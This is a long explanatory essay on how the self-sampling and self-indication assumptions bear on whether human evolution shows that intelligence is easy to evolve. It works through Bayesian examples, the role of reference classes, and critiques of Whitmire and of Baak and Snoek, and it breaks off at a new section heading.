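# What our own evolution says about how easily intelligence evolves: the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions

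## What is being asked, and what do the two assumptions say?

Human intelligence evolved through variation and selection, a process without foresight. Since the 1970s, several writers on artificial intelligence have argued that if such a process could produce human intelligence, then intelligence cannot be very hard to produce, and engineers, who can plan, should be able to build intelligent machines. This inference is the evolutionary argument.

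One weakness of the argument is that any species able to ask how hard intelligence is to evolve lives on a planet where it did evolve. This is true whether nearly every planet with life produces such a species or only one in a trillion does. Such a bias is called an observation selection effect, and it arises because nobody can observe a situation that contains no observers. Philosophers and physicists disagree about how to correct for it. The two leading rules, the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA), lead to different conclusions about what we can infer from our own evolution.

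### The evolutionary argument

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, the roboticist Moravec (1976) argued that technology and evolution share a limit. Both try out combinations of parts, and the work grows exponentially with the number of parts unless subassemblies are developed first and combined later. He concluded that a device too difficult for our technology should not have evolved either, and that designing the equal of something that did evolve is "not an impossibly difficult task". He compared this to flight, since birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people achieved it. He thought machines might match people as early as the next decade, but he based that date on trends in electronics, not on evolution.

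The philosopher David Chalmers put the argument in two premises in 2010. Evolution produced human intelligence, mechanically and without miracles; and if evolution can do that, then we can probably produce human-level artificial intelligence before long. A good deal happens inside the second premise. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, spelled out the steps, which run roughly as follows:

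1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so was not hard for evolution.
3. If it was not hard for evolution, then building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.
5. So engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before too long.

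The first premise is well established, and Shulman and Bostrom are willing to grant the fourth. The third needs support from outside the argument, some reason to think that human designers are good at this kind of problem. Shulman gives part of that reason in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, pointing out that people have theory and foresight while evolution has only random mutation near existing designs, and that people have mastered fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, which are relatively hard for evolution. On this view, evolution's success at a problem sets an upper limit on its difficulty, and the limit for engineers should be well below that. But as Shulman and Bostrom observe, too much confidence in engineers makes the argument pointless, because if engineers can solve even problems that are extremely difficult for evolution, nobody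 needs to know which problems were easy for it.

The second premise is at issue here. It looks almost trivial, since things that happen are usually not that hard to bring about, but more than one argument for the conclusion relies on it. Some forecasters ask how much computation it would take to rerun evolution on a computer, rather than arguing from the general difficulty of the problem. This approach, which later led to the "evolution anchor" in AI forecasts, also depends on the second premise. If Earth was one lucky planet among an enormous number of failures, a rerun of its history would most likely fail too. A reliable method would then have to simulate a great many planets.

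### Easy and hard evolution

Let *p* be the probability that a planet with life produces human-level intelligence, and let *N* be the number of planets with life in the whole universe, including the parts too far away for us to see. The easy hypothesis is that *p* is not far below 1. Shulman and Bostrom describe such a world as having many simple algorithms for intelligence. A smooth path of small improvements leads from the first primitive nervous systems to brains like ours, and most planets with life end up with intelligent inhabitants. The hard hypothesis is that *p* is extremely small, because workable designs are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and evolution needs extraordinary luck to find one. Shulman and Bostrom use one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ as an illustration.

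Anyone making a serious estimate would spread their credence over the whole range of *p*, not just these two extremes. The extremes are useful because they show most clearly which possibilities the evidence can and cannot distinguish.

If each planet is an independent trial, the expected number of planets with intelligence is *pN*, and the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, use this formula for questions about life elsewhere, and note that it almost exactly equals *pN* when *pN* is very small. If *p* is 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, a success anywhere is unlikely until *N* approaches 10¹⁰⁰⁰, so *N* has to cover the whole universe, not just Earth. Eric Baum used the number of creatures that have ever lived on Earth (very roughly 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰) to argue that evolution could not have searched by brute force. Shulman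 and Bostrom remark that he left the other planets out of the calculation.

Whether our evolution favours one hypothesis over the other is a question in Bayesian probability, which needs three terms. The *prior* is the credence we give a hypothesis before considering the evidence. The *likelihood* is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. The *posterior* is the credence after considering the evidence, and it is proportional to the prior multiplied by the likelihood. For two hypotheses, it is simplest to work with odds. The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the two likelihoods, so evidence with the same likelihood on both hypotheses leaves the odds unchanged, however striking it is.

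Echolocation shows how this works when no selection effect interferes. Suppose you think it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1% of the planets whose inhabitants are relevantly like us, or on all of them. Bats and dolphins have it, so it exists on Earth. The likelihood of that is 0.01 if echolocation is rare and 1 if it is universal, so even prior odds become 100 to 1 for universal echolocation, a credence of about 0.99. The inference is sound because people could have existed on a planet without echolocation, and if it were rare, they probably would not have observed it.

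In Shulman's example, a naive engineer sees that echolocation and intelligence both evolved on Earth and supposes that sonar and AI are comparably difficult. The engineer is treating Earth as a random planet with life. The likelihood of finding intelligence on such a planet is *p*, which is close to 1 if intelligence evolves easily and 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ if it is hard to evolve, so finding it would all but rule out the hard hypothesis. But nobody can sample planets this way, because the planets where intelligence failed to evolve have no one on them to observe the failure. If Earth is instead a random planet *with a civilisation on it*, the likelihood of finding that intelligence evolved is 1 under either hypothesis. The same is true of anything that intelligence required along the way. If nervous systems are necessary for minds like ours, every such mind will find nervous systems in its ancestry, whether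 they evolve easily or almost never.

So the verdict turns on which population Earth, or its inhabitants, may stand for. SSA and SIA are two attempts at a general answer.

### The two assumptions

Under SSA, you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the actual observers in your *reference class*. That class might be all humans, all intelligent beings, or only creatures with exactly your memories, and SSA does not specify which. It also does not assume that you were actually selected at random. Brewer and colleagues compare the rule to the game-show puzzle in which a prize sits behind one of three doors. A contestant may give each door a probability of one third without believing that a random process placed the prize.

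The physicist Brandon Carter pioneered this way of reasoning in 1983, in an argument about what the timing of evolution on Earth implies about how rare intelligence is. The philosopher John Leslie developed it, and Nick Bostrom named it and worked it out at length in *Anthropic Bias* (2002).

Suppose a hypothesis implies that the reference class contains *R* observers, *n* of whom have the same evidence as you. Under SSA, the likelihood of your evidence on that hypothesis is *n*/*R*. A hypothesis therefore gains support if it implies that such observers are a larger share of the class, but not if it merely implies that there are more of them.

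SIA adds that your existence is itself evidence, and that it favours hypotheses in proportion to how many observers in your situation they imply. To apply this, Shulman and Bostrom multiply each possible world's ordinary probability by the number of observers in it whose situation you could not tell apart from your own, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. They then divide each world's share equally among those observers, since you might be any of them.

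Strictly speaking, SIA is an addition to SSA, but "SIA" has become shorthand for the two together. SIA multiplies a world's probability by *R*, because a world with more observers offers more chances of being one of them, and SSA multiplies it by *n*/*R*. When the two are combined, *R* cancels, leaving *n*. Someone who accepts both assumptions therefore does not have to decide whether chimpanzees or distant aliens belong in the reference class, whereas someone who accepts SSA alone sometimes must.

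The idea behind SIA arose as a reply to Carter and Leslie's doomsday argument. They argued that if humanity has a long and populous future, we are among the very first people who will ever live, which would be surprising, so humanity will probably end sooner than we thought. The reply is that one is also more likely to exist at all if the human race is long-lived. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, credits Dieks with first discussing this reply and shows that it exactly cancels the doomsday conclusion. Olum defends the principle behind it, which Bostrom named the "self-indication assumption" but rejects.

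Both rules are still used in science. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) applies them to whether we could be living in a pocket of the universe that some spreading process has not yet reached. SSA gives little information about how much of the universe has already been filled, as long as every scenario contains some observers like us. SIA gives more weight to the scenarios with more observers. The same pattern holds for the evolution of intelligence, but it is easier to follow in an example with small numbers.

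### God's Coin Toss

God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in separate rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in separate rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Nobody can see into another room or communicate with anyone else. You know all of this, and you wake up in one of the rooms. How confident should you be that the coin landed heads before you see your room number, and how confident after you learn that it is from 1 to 10?

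Under SSA, with everyone God creates in the reference class, the odds stay even until you see your room number. All you know before then is that you are in a room, and that is true of everyone in the class whichever way the coin fell, so the likelihood is 1 on both hypotheses. Then you see that your room is one of the first ten. A person drawn at random from the class was certain to be in one of those rooms if the coin landed heads, but had a chance of only 10 in 1,000, or 1 in 100, if it landed tails. The odds are now 100 to 1 for heads, so your credence in heads is 100/101, or about 0.99.

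SIA favours tails before you see your room number, because there are a thousand people in your situation if the coin landed tails and only ten if it landed heads. Multiplying the even prior odds by those numbers gives 100 to 1 for tails. Your room number then favours heads by a factor of 100, as it did under SSA, which brings the odds back to even. You can get the same result more directly by counting, since there are ten ways for you to be in one of the first ten rooms whether the coin landed heads or tails.

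Each rule makes you nearly certain how a fair coin fell, but only at one stage. SIA does so when you know only that you exist, and SSA does so when you learn which room you are in. The SSA result also depends on the reference class. If the class contains only people who have found themselves in rooms 1 to 10, then everybody in it shares your evidence whichever way the coin fell, and the odds stay even throughout.

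Olum traces the disagreement to the treatment of people who might have existed but do not. Suppose God skips the coin toss and creates both groups, so that there are 1,010 real people. Olum, Leslie and Bostrom agree that before looking, you should think you are far more likely to be in the large group. They also agree that if you then find yourself in one of the first ten rooms, you should think the two groups equally likely. SIA applies the same reasoning to the coin toss, where only one of the groups ever exists, but SSA without SIA does not.

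Two thought experiments show what each side assumes. In both, you already exist in a large pool of volunteers, and a coin decides whether the experimenter fills ten rooms (heads) or a thousand (tails). In the first, she picks people from the pool at random. Being picked is then strong evidence for tails, because you were a hundred times as likely to be picked for a thousand rooms as for ten. In the second, she guarantees you a place and picks only the others at random. Being picked is then no evidence about the coin, but a low room number is strong evidence for heads. People agree on both answers but disagree about whether coming into existence is like being picked from the pool or like having a guaranteed place.

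The question about evolution has the same structure. Easy evolution corresponds to tails and hard evolution to heads, and the people in the rooms correspond to the observers who would exist somewhere in the universe under each hypothesis. If our only evidence is that we evolved, we are like someone who has woken up in a room and not yet seen its number. At that stage, SSA leaves the odds unchanged, while SIA shifts them in proportion to the number of people.

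## Does our own evolution count as evidence under the self-sampling assumption?

In God's Coin Toss, somebody wakes up however the coin lands, because God creates at least ten people, but evolution might produce nobody. If intelligence is hard enough to evolve and the universe has few enough planets, probably nobody will ever exist. Our existence is then evidence against the hypothesis that intelligence is hard to evolve, even under SSA. SSA leaves the odds between the easy and hard hypotheses unchanged only when both make it nearly certain that intelligent life will evolve somewhere.

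### The chance that anyone exists

Suppose the reference class consists of all evolved intelligent beings. Under SSA, the likelihood of your evidence is the share of the class that has it, and everyone in this class finds that intelligence evolved on their planet. The share is therefore 1, whether the class occupies one planet or a billion. But if intelligence fails everywhere, the class is empty and nobody has the evidence, so the likelihood in that case is 0. A value of *p* does not settle which case occurs, only how probable each one is. The likelihood of our evidence is the average of the two, weighted by those probabilities:

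1 × (probability that at least one planet succeeds) + 0 × (probability that none does) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

For small *p* this is very close to 1 − e⁻ᵖᴺ, so it depends almost entirely on *pN*, the expected number of planets with intelligence. Once *pN* reaches 5, the likelihood is above 0.99, and making intelligence easier to evolve barely raises it.

Suppose you give equal credence to *p* = 0.1 and *p* = 10⁻¹², and there are 10²² planets with life. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal 2006) estimates that this is about the most the observable universe could hold, allowing one for every star. The easy hypothesis then implies about 10²¹ planets with intelligence and the hard one about 10¹⁰. Under SSA this difference is irrelevant, because even on the hard hypothesis the probability that intelligence evolves on none of the planets is negligible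 (written out as a decimal, it begins with more than four billion zeros). Both hypotheses make it almost certain that intelligence evolves somewhere, so the odds stay even.

With only a million planets, the expected number of successes is about 100,000 on the easy hypothesis and one millionth on the hard one. The likelihoods are 1 and one in a million, so the odds become a million to one in favor of easy evolution. The table covers the sizes in between, and the likelihood on the easy hypothesis is 1 in every row.

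| Planets with life (*N*) | Expected planets with intelligence if *p* = 10⁻¹² | Likelihood if *p* = 10⁻¹² | Odds for easy under SSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 to 1 |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.01 | 0.00995 | 100 to 1 |
| 10¹¹ | 0.1 | 0.095 | 10.5 to 1 |
| 10¹² | 1 | 0.63 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 10¹³ | 10 | 0.99995 | 1 to 1 |
| 10²² | 10¹⁰ | 1 | 1 to 1 |

The odds fall in inverse proportion to *N* until *N* reaches about 1/*p*, and then they level off. (SIA would give 10¹¹ to 1 in every row.) So under SSA our existence is evidence against values of *p* below about 1/*N*, but it provides almost no evidence about the values above. Suppose *N* is 10²² and someone spreads their credence about *p* evenly over the powers of ten from 10⁻³⁰ to 1. Taking our existence into account raises their credence that *p* is above one in a thousand from 10% to about 13%.

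Neal discusses a real example, Marochnik's 1983 theory that Earth-like planets form only in a band of the galaxy where the stars keep pace with the spiral arms. The band might cover between 1% and 10% of the galaxy, so a rival theory with such planets everywhere implies ten to a hundred times as many observers. Someone who accepts SSA but not SIA, and who does not yet know where in the galaxy the Sun lies, has no reason to prefer the rival. Neal estimates that they would have a reason only if the band covered less than about 10⁻²⁰ of the galaxy.

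The condition is much harder to meet with Shulman and Bostrom's figure of one success in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets. For an even chance that anyone exists, *N* must be about 7 × 10⁹⁹⁹, and for a 95% chance about 3 × 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The universe would need to contain some 10⁹⁷⁸ regions as large as the one we can observe. If it contained only this one, the likelihood of our existence on their hard hypothesis would be 10⁻⁹⁷⁸, and SSA would count against that hypothesis almost as strongly as SIA does. Their conclusion that our existence favours neither scenario under SSA therefore depends on the universe being vastly larger than the part we can observe, which it may well be. Neal notes that inflationary cosmology, on which the early universe expanded extremely fast, favours an infinite universe, and in an infinite universe someone is certain to exist for any value of *p* above zero.

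Nobody knows the size of the universe, but SSA comes close to neutrality as long as an enormous universe is a serious possibility. Suppose you have a credence of one half that the universe is infinite, or at least far larger than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets, and otherwise think it no larger than what we can see. If you also think that the size of the universe has no bearing on *p*, the likelihood of our existence on the hard hypothesis is about one half, so the odds for easy evolution go from even to only 2 to 1. You can no longer believe both that intelligence is extremely hard to evolve and that the universe is small, because if intelligence is that hard to evolve, our existence is overwhelming evidence that the universe is huge.

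It follows that more planets make our existence weaker evidence about *p*, contrary to a common intuition. Balbi and Lingam (2023), in *Beyond Mediocrity*, worked this out for the origin of life, where the likelihood has the same form, *N* is the number of habitable planets in the Milky Way, and *p* is the probability that life arises on one of them. They started from a prior that gives equal weight to every power of ten down to 10⁻¹⁵. If the galaxy has ten habitable planets, someone with this prior who learns that life arose can be 95% confident that *p* is above 0.015. With ten thousand planets the bound drops to about 5 × 10⁻⁵, and with ten million to 10⁻⁷. Strongly optimistic and strongly pessimistic priors hardly changed, whatever the number of planets. Even these bounds are too high, because Balbi and Lingam count only the planets in our own galaxy, and a species in any other galaxy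 would have had the same evidence. With 10²² planets, every value of *p* they consider is far above 1/*N*, so someone with the equal-weight prior learns nothing.

### Full indexical conditioning

The quantity 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ is the probability that *someone* exists, but you also know that you exist, with your own particular memories. Leaving out part of what you know can give you the wrong answer, and Neal gives an example in which that wrong answer has the same mathematical form as this quantity.

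Suppose an experimenter recruits you and an unknown number of other people, anywhere from none to nineteen. Each of you sits alone and tosses a coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. The probability that *you* would get this sequence is 1/8 however many others there are, so your result doesn't favour a larger group. It would seem to if you treated your evidence as "somebody got heads, tails, tails", because the probability of that with *n* people is 1 − (7/8)ⁿ, which rises with *n*. The fact that you were recruited does favour a larger group, since it is twenty times as likely with twenty places as with one. Using the "somebody" description instead would make a group of twenty only about seven times as probable as a group of one.

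Neal concludes that you should use everything you remember, however trivial, and treat the existence of someone with exactly those memories as your evidence. He calls this full non-indexical conditioning ("indexical" information is information about which person you are). The more people there are, the more likely one of them is to have your memories, so unless the universe is unimaginably large, the method gives the same results as SIA. Applied to evolution, it would replace 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ with a quantity proportional to *p*.

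Brewer and colleagues accept the demand to use all your memories but add a step, and they call the result full indexical conditioning. They imagine a reasoner named Alice, whose evidence has two parts. One is that a person with all of Alice's characteristics exists. The other is that, out of everyone in the reference class, she is the one whose memories are under examination. The likelihood is the product of the two probabilities:

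1. Suppose the universe contains *M* observers, and each has a tiny probability ε of being exactly like Alice. The probability that Alice exists is then ε*M*.
2. If she exists, the probability that she is the one selected is 1/*M*.
3. The product is ε whenever there is at least one observer, and 0 when there are none.
4. Averaged over the possible values of *M*, this gives ε times the probability that *M* is at least 1, or ε(1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ).

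Since ε is the same on every hypothesis, it doesn't affect the odds. Alice can therefore use every memory she has and still arrive at SSA's likelihood formula, which doesn't depend on ignoring information. A larger population makes her existence more probable and her selection less probable by the same factor. (Brewer and colleagues write *p* as the probability of life times the probability of observers given life, and let *N* count the places where life could start.)

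The argument then depends on the selection step. Brewer and colleagues describe a professor who writes a program to draw conclusions from any user's memories and who cannot predict which of the *M* observers will run it. Neal had considered the same idea and rejected it because he thought it required each person to have some unique "essence" beyond their memories. Without this step, if Alice starts with equal credence in every power of ten, the existence term alone makes her 99.9% confident that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand, and she could conclude this in a jail cell without seeing the sky. Brewer and colleagues find this unacceptable, but someone who accepts SIA does not. Their derivation makes SSA's assumptions clear, but it will not persuade anyone who rejects the selection step.

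### The effect of the reference class

So far the reference class has contained only evolved intelligent beings. SSA does not specify which class to use, but Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice does not affect substantive conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question.

In their illustration, Alice was born in Wales and knows nothing about the populations of countries. If the reference class is everyone in Wales and the United States, the likelihood of her evidence is the Welsh share of that total. If the class is everyone in the United Kingdom and North America, the likelihood is the Welsh share of a larger total, which equals the British share of that total multiplied by the Welsh share of Britain. If Alice wants to know how much of Britain is Welsh, the British share of the total is irrelevant, and she reaches the same answer as before. But the class must not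 be too small. If it left out everyone in Britain who is not Welsh, she could learn nothing about the Welsh share of Britain.

Their claim can be tested on evolution by putting all animals in the class. Let *A* be the number of other animals that live on a typical planet with life over its history, and *H* the number of human-like beings on a planet where intelligence evolves. The universe then contains about *NA* animals and *pNH* human-like beings, and the share of the class that is human-like is

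*pH* / (*A* + *pH*)

Shulman and Bostrom cite a figure of 10¹⁹ insects alive now, so *A* is at least 10¹⁹ on Earth, while *H* is about 10¹¹ so far. Even if *p* were 1, *pH* would be a hundred-millionth of *A*, so the share is almost exactly *pH*/*A*, which is proportional to *p*. The share is 10⁻⁹ for *p* = 0.1 and 10⁻²⁰ for *p* = 10⁻¹². Finding that you are human rather than an insect therefore favours easy evolution by 10¹¹ to 1, just as SIA would. The size of the universe no longer matters, because adding planets adds animals and people in the same proportion.

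Full indexical conditioning gives the same result. Alice's existence still has probability ε*M*, but the probability of her selection falls from 1/*M* to 1/(*NA* + *M*), so *M* no longer cancels. The choice of class therefore matters here, even though the class grew larger. As in the Welsh example, enlarging it multiplied the likelihood by a new factor, but this factor is the intelligent share of all animals, which depends on *p*, the quantity in question. Brewer and colleagues allow for such a dependence in an appendix, which adds a correction for cases where the unknown proportions are related. They also accept that being a conscious human is weak evidence that humans make up a large part of all conscious beings. This evidence is weak when the possible shares are all of ordinary size, but the same rule produces enormous shifts in probability when *p* may lie anywhere from 1 down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

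Their own standard for a large enough reference class is a further problem for their conclusion that our existence is nearly uninformative. Alice had to include British people who are not Welsh to learn what share of Britain is Welsh, so by the same reasoning she should include creatures from living planets that did not produce intelligence to learn what share of living planets do. Their calculation for life in the universe uses a class of "conscious observers", which they deliberately leave vague. If dogs and ants belong to it, their conclusion does not follow. They cannot easily exclude animals as the wrong sort of thing, because they say that a reference class has no essential connection with consciousness and could consist of rocks.

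The result depends on how many members the class has on planets where intelligence failed to evolve. If it has none there, the likelihood is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. If it has 10⁹ per living planet, perhaps because only animals as clever as crows qualify, the odds in the example are still about nine billion to one in favor of easy evolution. With one member per planet, they are 11 to 1. The boundary of the class also determines which part of evolution the inference covers. If the class begins with animals, being human is evidence that the path from animals to people is easy, but it is not evidence about the path from microbes to animals, because a planet with only microbes has no members in the class.

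A class containing only creatures with exactly your memories has a similar effect for a different reason. Everyone in it shares your evidence, so the likelihood of that evidence is the probability that the class has any members. This probability rises with the number of intelligent beings, and it is again proportional to *p* unless a being with your memories is nearly certain to exist anyway. Brewer and colleagues warn against this case when they say that too small a class leads to SIA's conclusions. "Humans" is ambiguous for the same reason. Shulman and Bostrom treat it as equivalent to "evolved intelligent beings", which works if the word covers any creature of our general kind. If it means *Homo sapiens*, a species that evolution would hardly ever produce twice, the class is much less likely to have members when intelligence is rare.

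| Reference class | Likelihood | Odds for *p* = 0.1 over *p* = 10⁻¹², with *N* = 10²² | The same, with *N* = 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatures with exactly your memories | proportional to *p* | 10¹¹ to 1 | 10¹¹ to 1 |
| Evolved intelligent beings | 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ | 1 to 1 | 10⁶ to 1 |
| All animals | *pH*/(*A* + *pH*) | 10¹¹ to 1 | 10¹¹ to 1 |

The first row changes if the universe is large enough to contain duplicates of you. Neal counts one bit of memory for each of the brain's hundred billion neurons, which gives about 10 to the power of 30 billion possible sets of memories. The part of the universe we can see contains at most 10⁴² observers. In an infinite universe, someone with your memories exists for any value of *p* above zero, so the narrow class leaves the odds even. The class of all animals still favours easy evolution, provided that proportions make sense in an infinite population.

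Shulman avoids part of the problem by sampling planets with civilisations instead of individual observers. A planet with many observers then counts no more than a planet with few. But the reference class by definition excludes planets where intelligence failed to evolve, so our own evolution is neutral evidence about how easily intelligence evolves. SSA by itself does not require this choice of class, though it may be sensible, since only members of a civilisation can ask how hard civilisations are to produce.

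### The old-evidence objection

Some astrobiologists think the selection effect rests on a mistake. In *Abiogenesis* (2022), Whitmire disputes Carter's argument about the origin of life, but the objection applies equally to intelligence. On Whitmire's reading, Carter assigns probability 1 to life on Earth whether life starts easily or not, because we already know that it is here. Whitmire replies that, by the same reasoning, anything we already know would have probability 1. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence, following Clark Glymour.

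Suppose you give equal credence to a coin's being fair and its having two heads, and then it lands heads three times. Before the tosses, the probability of three heads was 1/8 if the coin was fair and 1 if it had two heads, so your credence that it is fair should fall to 1/9. Now that the tosses are over, the probability of three heads is in one sense 1 on either hypothesis, but if you used that probability, you could never learn anything from the tosses, which is absurd. Whitmire argues that we should likewise evaluate the probability of life on Earth as of a time before life arose. At that time it was higher if life starts easily, so the existence of life is evidence that it does.

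*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (Whitmire 2025) quantifies the argument. The time that life typically needs to arise depends mostly on chemistry, and the time a planet stays habitable depends mostly on its star, so the two timescales are independent and unlikely to be close. As a check, Whitmire compared the half-lives of some 3,000 radioactive nuclides with the length of a year and found only 38 within a factor of ten. So life typically needs either much less time than a planet stays habitable or much more. In the first case, its probability of arising on Earth was close to 1, and in the second it was below 1/10. If the two hypotheses have equal priors, the first ends with a credence above 0.91. The 2022 paper reached a stronger conclusion by building the timescale argument into the priors, which gave the second hypothesis almost no credence from the start. Whitmire has since called that step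 incorrect.

Whitmire is right about the coin and right to reject the argument that "we know it happened, so its probability is 1", but SSA does not rely on that argument. We already knew about bats, just as we already knew that we exist, and under SSA echolocation still supports a strong conclusion. The likelihood 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ is also the probability before anything evolved. It is close to 1 when there are enough planets for observers to be likely to evolve somewhere, and it can be tiny when there are few. Whitmire considers the probability that life would arise on *Earth*, whereas SSA uses the probability that observers would arise somewhere and find themselves on a planet with life.

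We chose Earth as our example after life had evolved here, because we live here. Whitmire argues that Earth can stand for all planets of its kind because it was no different from them before life began. That would be a good argument if someone had chosen Earth at that time and waited to see what happened. Imagine a million coins, either all fair or all two-headed. Each is tossed three times, and a reporter is sent to one that landed heads every time. If the coins are fair, about 125,000 of them qualify, and if they are two-headed, all of them do. The reporter sees three heads either way, so she learns nothing about which kind of coins they are. If she had chosen her coin before the tosses, three heads would have favoured two-headed coins by 8 to 1.

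Balbi and Lingam make the same point with an urn of red and white balls. If someone draws one ball and it is white, you should suspect that white balls are common. But if you sleep while someone draws ball after ball, and they wake you only when a white one appears, you learn only that the urn contains at least one white ball.

These examples show that old evidence alone does not give Whitmire's conclusion. They do not show that the conclusion is false, because they assume that the observer has a guaranteed place. The reporter has her job, and the sleeper will wake as long as there is any white ball. Someone who accepts SIA would say that each successful coin produces its own reporter, who would otherwise never have existed. There would then be eight times as many reporters if the coins are two-headed, which brings back the odds of 8 to 1. Whitmire's likelihood ratio for a single planet,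 the value of *p* on one hypothesis divided by its value on the other, equals SIA's ratio when the number of planets is fixed, so the argument from old evidence is equivalent to SIA. Whitmire does not recognise this, and mentions SIA in the 2025 paper as a further, controversial consideration in favour of easy abiogenesis. Using both would count the same evidence twice.

Whitmire's most persuasive example is about conception. Suppose that half of all couples use contraception and have a 1% chance of conceiving in a year, while the other half use none and have an 85% chance. Your existence seems good evidence that your parents used none, with a probability of about 0.99. SSA gives the same answer, because both kinds of couple exist in this world and about 99% of the people born in it have parents who used no contraception. In the question about evolution, however, *p* is the same for every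 planet, and we do not know its value. The corresponding question is whether conception is easy or hard for all couples everywhere. Whitmire's 2025 paper also poses this version and again gives an answer above 0.91, but the intuition behind the first version does not support that answer. With billions of couples, plenty of people would be born even if conception were hard, and each of them would know that they existed. SSA therefore leaves the odds even, and only SIA or something equivalent to it yields Whitmire's figure.

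### A lower limit on the number of civilisations

Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, accept Whitmire's argument and apply it to the Drake equation. The equation multiplies the number of stars by a series of fractions to estimate how many civilisations are now sending detectable signals. Baak and Snoek treat humanity as one observed case. If the expected number of such civilisations in the observable universe is *n*, the probability of at least one is 1 − e⁻ⁿ. That probability is below 5% when *n* is below 0.051, so they rule out smaller values at 95% confidence. Scaled to the number of stars in our galaxy, the lower limit is 8 × 10⁻¹³.

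The limit greatly changes one well-known estimate. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord let each factor in the Drake equation vary over its full range of uncertainty and found a substantial chance that we are alone. When Baak and Snoek repeated the exercise, 26% of the resulting values put the expected number of civilisations in the observable universe below 1. After they removed the values below their limit, only 2.4% did. For our galaxy the proportion fell less, from 48% to 32%. They also calculate that if the expected number is exactly 1, the existence of one civilisation leaves a 42% chance that there are others. They acknowledge that all this depends on treating our existence as informative, which is still in dispute.

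Baak and Snoek use the probability that someone exists as their likelihood, which is not what Whitmire's argument calls for. If Earth were representative of all planets, the likelihood would be the chance of success on a single planet, and our existence would count far more heavily against very small values of *n*. Baak and Snoek's formula does follow from SSA, without any appeal to old evidence. But they apply it to the observable universe, and that is legitimate only if nothing lies beyond it.

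Suppose the whole universe consists of 10¹⁰⁰ regions, each as large as the one we can observe, and the expected number of civilisations per region is 10⁻⁵⁰. About 10⁵⁰ civilisations then exist, nearly all of them alone in the part of the universe they can see. Each could repeat Baak and Snoek's calculation and conclude with 95% confidence that the expected number per region is above 0.051, but all of them would be wrong. Whitmire makes a similar mistake on a smaller scale. He treats our planet as if someone had chosen it in advance, and Baak and Snoek treat our region of 2 × 10²² stars the same way. For any group of *k* planets chosen in advance, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. This is Whitmire's likelihood when *k* is 1, which gives the same odds as SIA, and SSA's likelihood when *k* is the total number of planets. Baak and Snoek's *k* lies in between, and their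 likelihood penalises very small values of *p* as SIA does.

Even if we accept the limit, it gives little support to the evolutionary argument, which needs *p* to be not far below 1. With 10²² living planets, an expected number of 0.051 corresponds to a *p* of about 5 × 10⁻²⁴, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ if only one civilisation in a million is active at any given time. A *p* of 10⁻¹⁵ is above both values, but an engineer who reran the history of life on a planet like ours would then need about 10¹⁵ attempts to expect one success.

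## How does the self-indication assumption restore the inference, and how far?

Under SSA, a universe with ten billion civilisations and one with a billion trillion explain our existence equally well. SIA gives more credence to the second because it weights each hypothesis by the number of people it puts in our situation. In a simple calculation, this leaves the hard hypothesis with almost no credence. The result is less clear once the calculation includes the Earth's age and the absence of visible signs of other civilisations.

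### Weighting worlds by their observers

Suppose again that there are 10²² planets with life, and that you give equal credence to *p* = 0.1 and *p* = 10⁻¹². Applied to this case, Shulman and Bostrom's procedure runs as follows:

1. Give each hypothesis its ordinary probability, here one half.
2. Count the people it implies whose situation you could not tell apart from your own. The easy hypothesis implies about 10²¹ planets with intelligence and the hard one about 10¹⁰. If civilisations contain the same number of such people on average, the counts are in the ratio 10¹¹ to 1.
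3. Multiply each probability by its count, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. The hard hypothesis ends up with a credence of one in a hundred billion, and the easy one with the rest.
4. Divide each hypothesis's share equally among the people you counted for it. This step does not affect *p*, but you need it for questions such as which of those planets you live on.

The ratio does not depend on the number of planets. A universe where nobody evolves adds nothing to the count, so SIA needs no separate term for the chance that anyone exists.

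In Shulman and Bostrom's scenarios, SIA shifts the odds against the hard hypothesis by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and ordinary evidence could hardly offset that. They point out that even if biology favoured the hard hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts SIA should be glad to risk ten billion dollars to win a cent by betting against it. Critics of SIA call such confidence presumptuous.

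The choice of reference class matters a great deal under SSA alone, but it has no effect once SIA is added, because the size of the class cancels. If the class contains all animals, again with *A* other animals per living planet and *H* human-like beings per planet with intelligence, SIA multiplies the hypothesis's probability by the size of the class, *N*(*A* + *pH*), and SSA multiplies it by the human-like share, *pH*/(*A* + *pH*). The product is *NpH*, the number of human-like beings. If the class contains only evolved intelligent beings, SIA multiplies by *NpH* and SSA by 1, so the product is the same.

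Neal proves the general result for any class broad enough to include everyone who could have observed what you have observed. He illustrates it with the theory that bacteria are intelligent. There are about 10²¹ bacteria for every human on Earth, so SIA raises the odds of this theory by a factor of 10²¹. But if bacteria were intelligent, almost all intelligent beings would be bacteria, and you are not one. SSA therefore lowers the odds by the same factor, leaving the theory as implausible as before.

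### Conditioning on everything you remember

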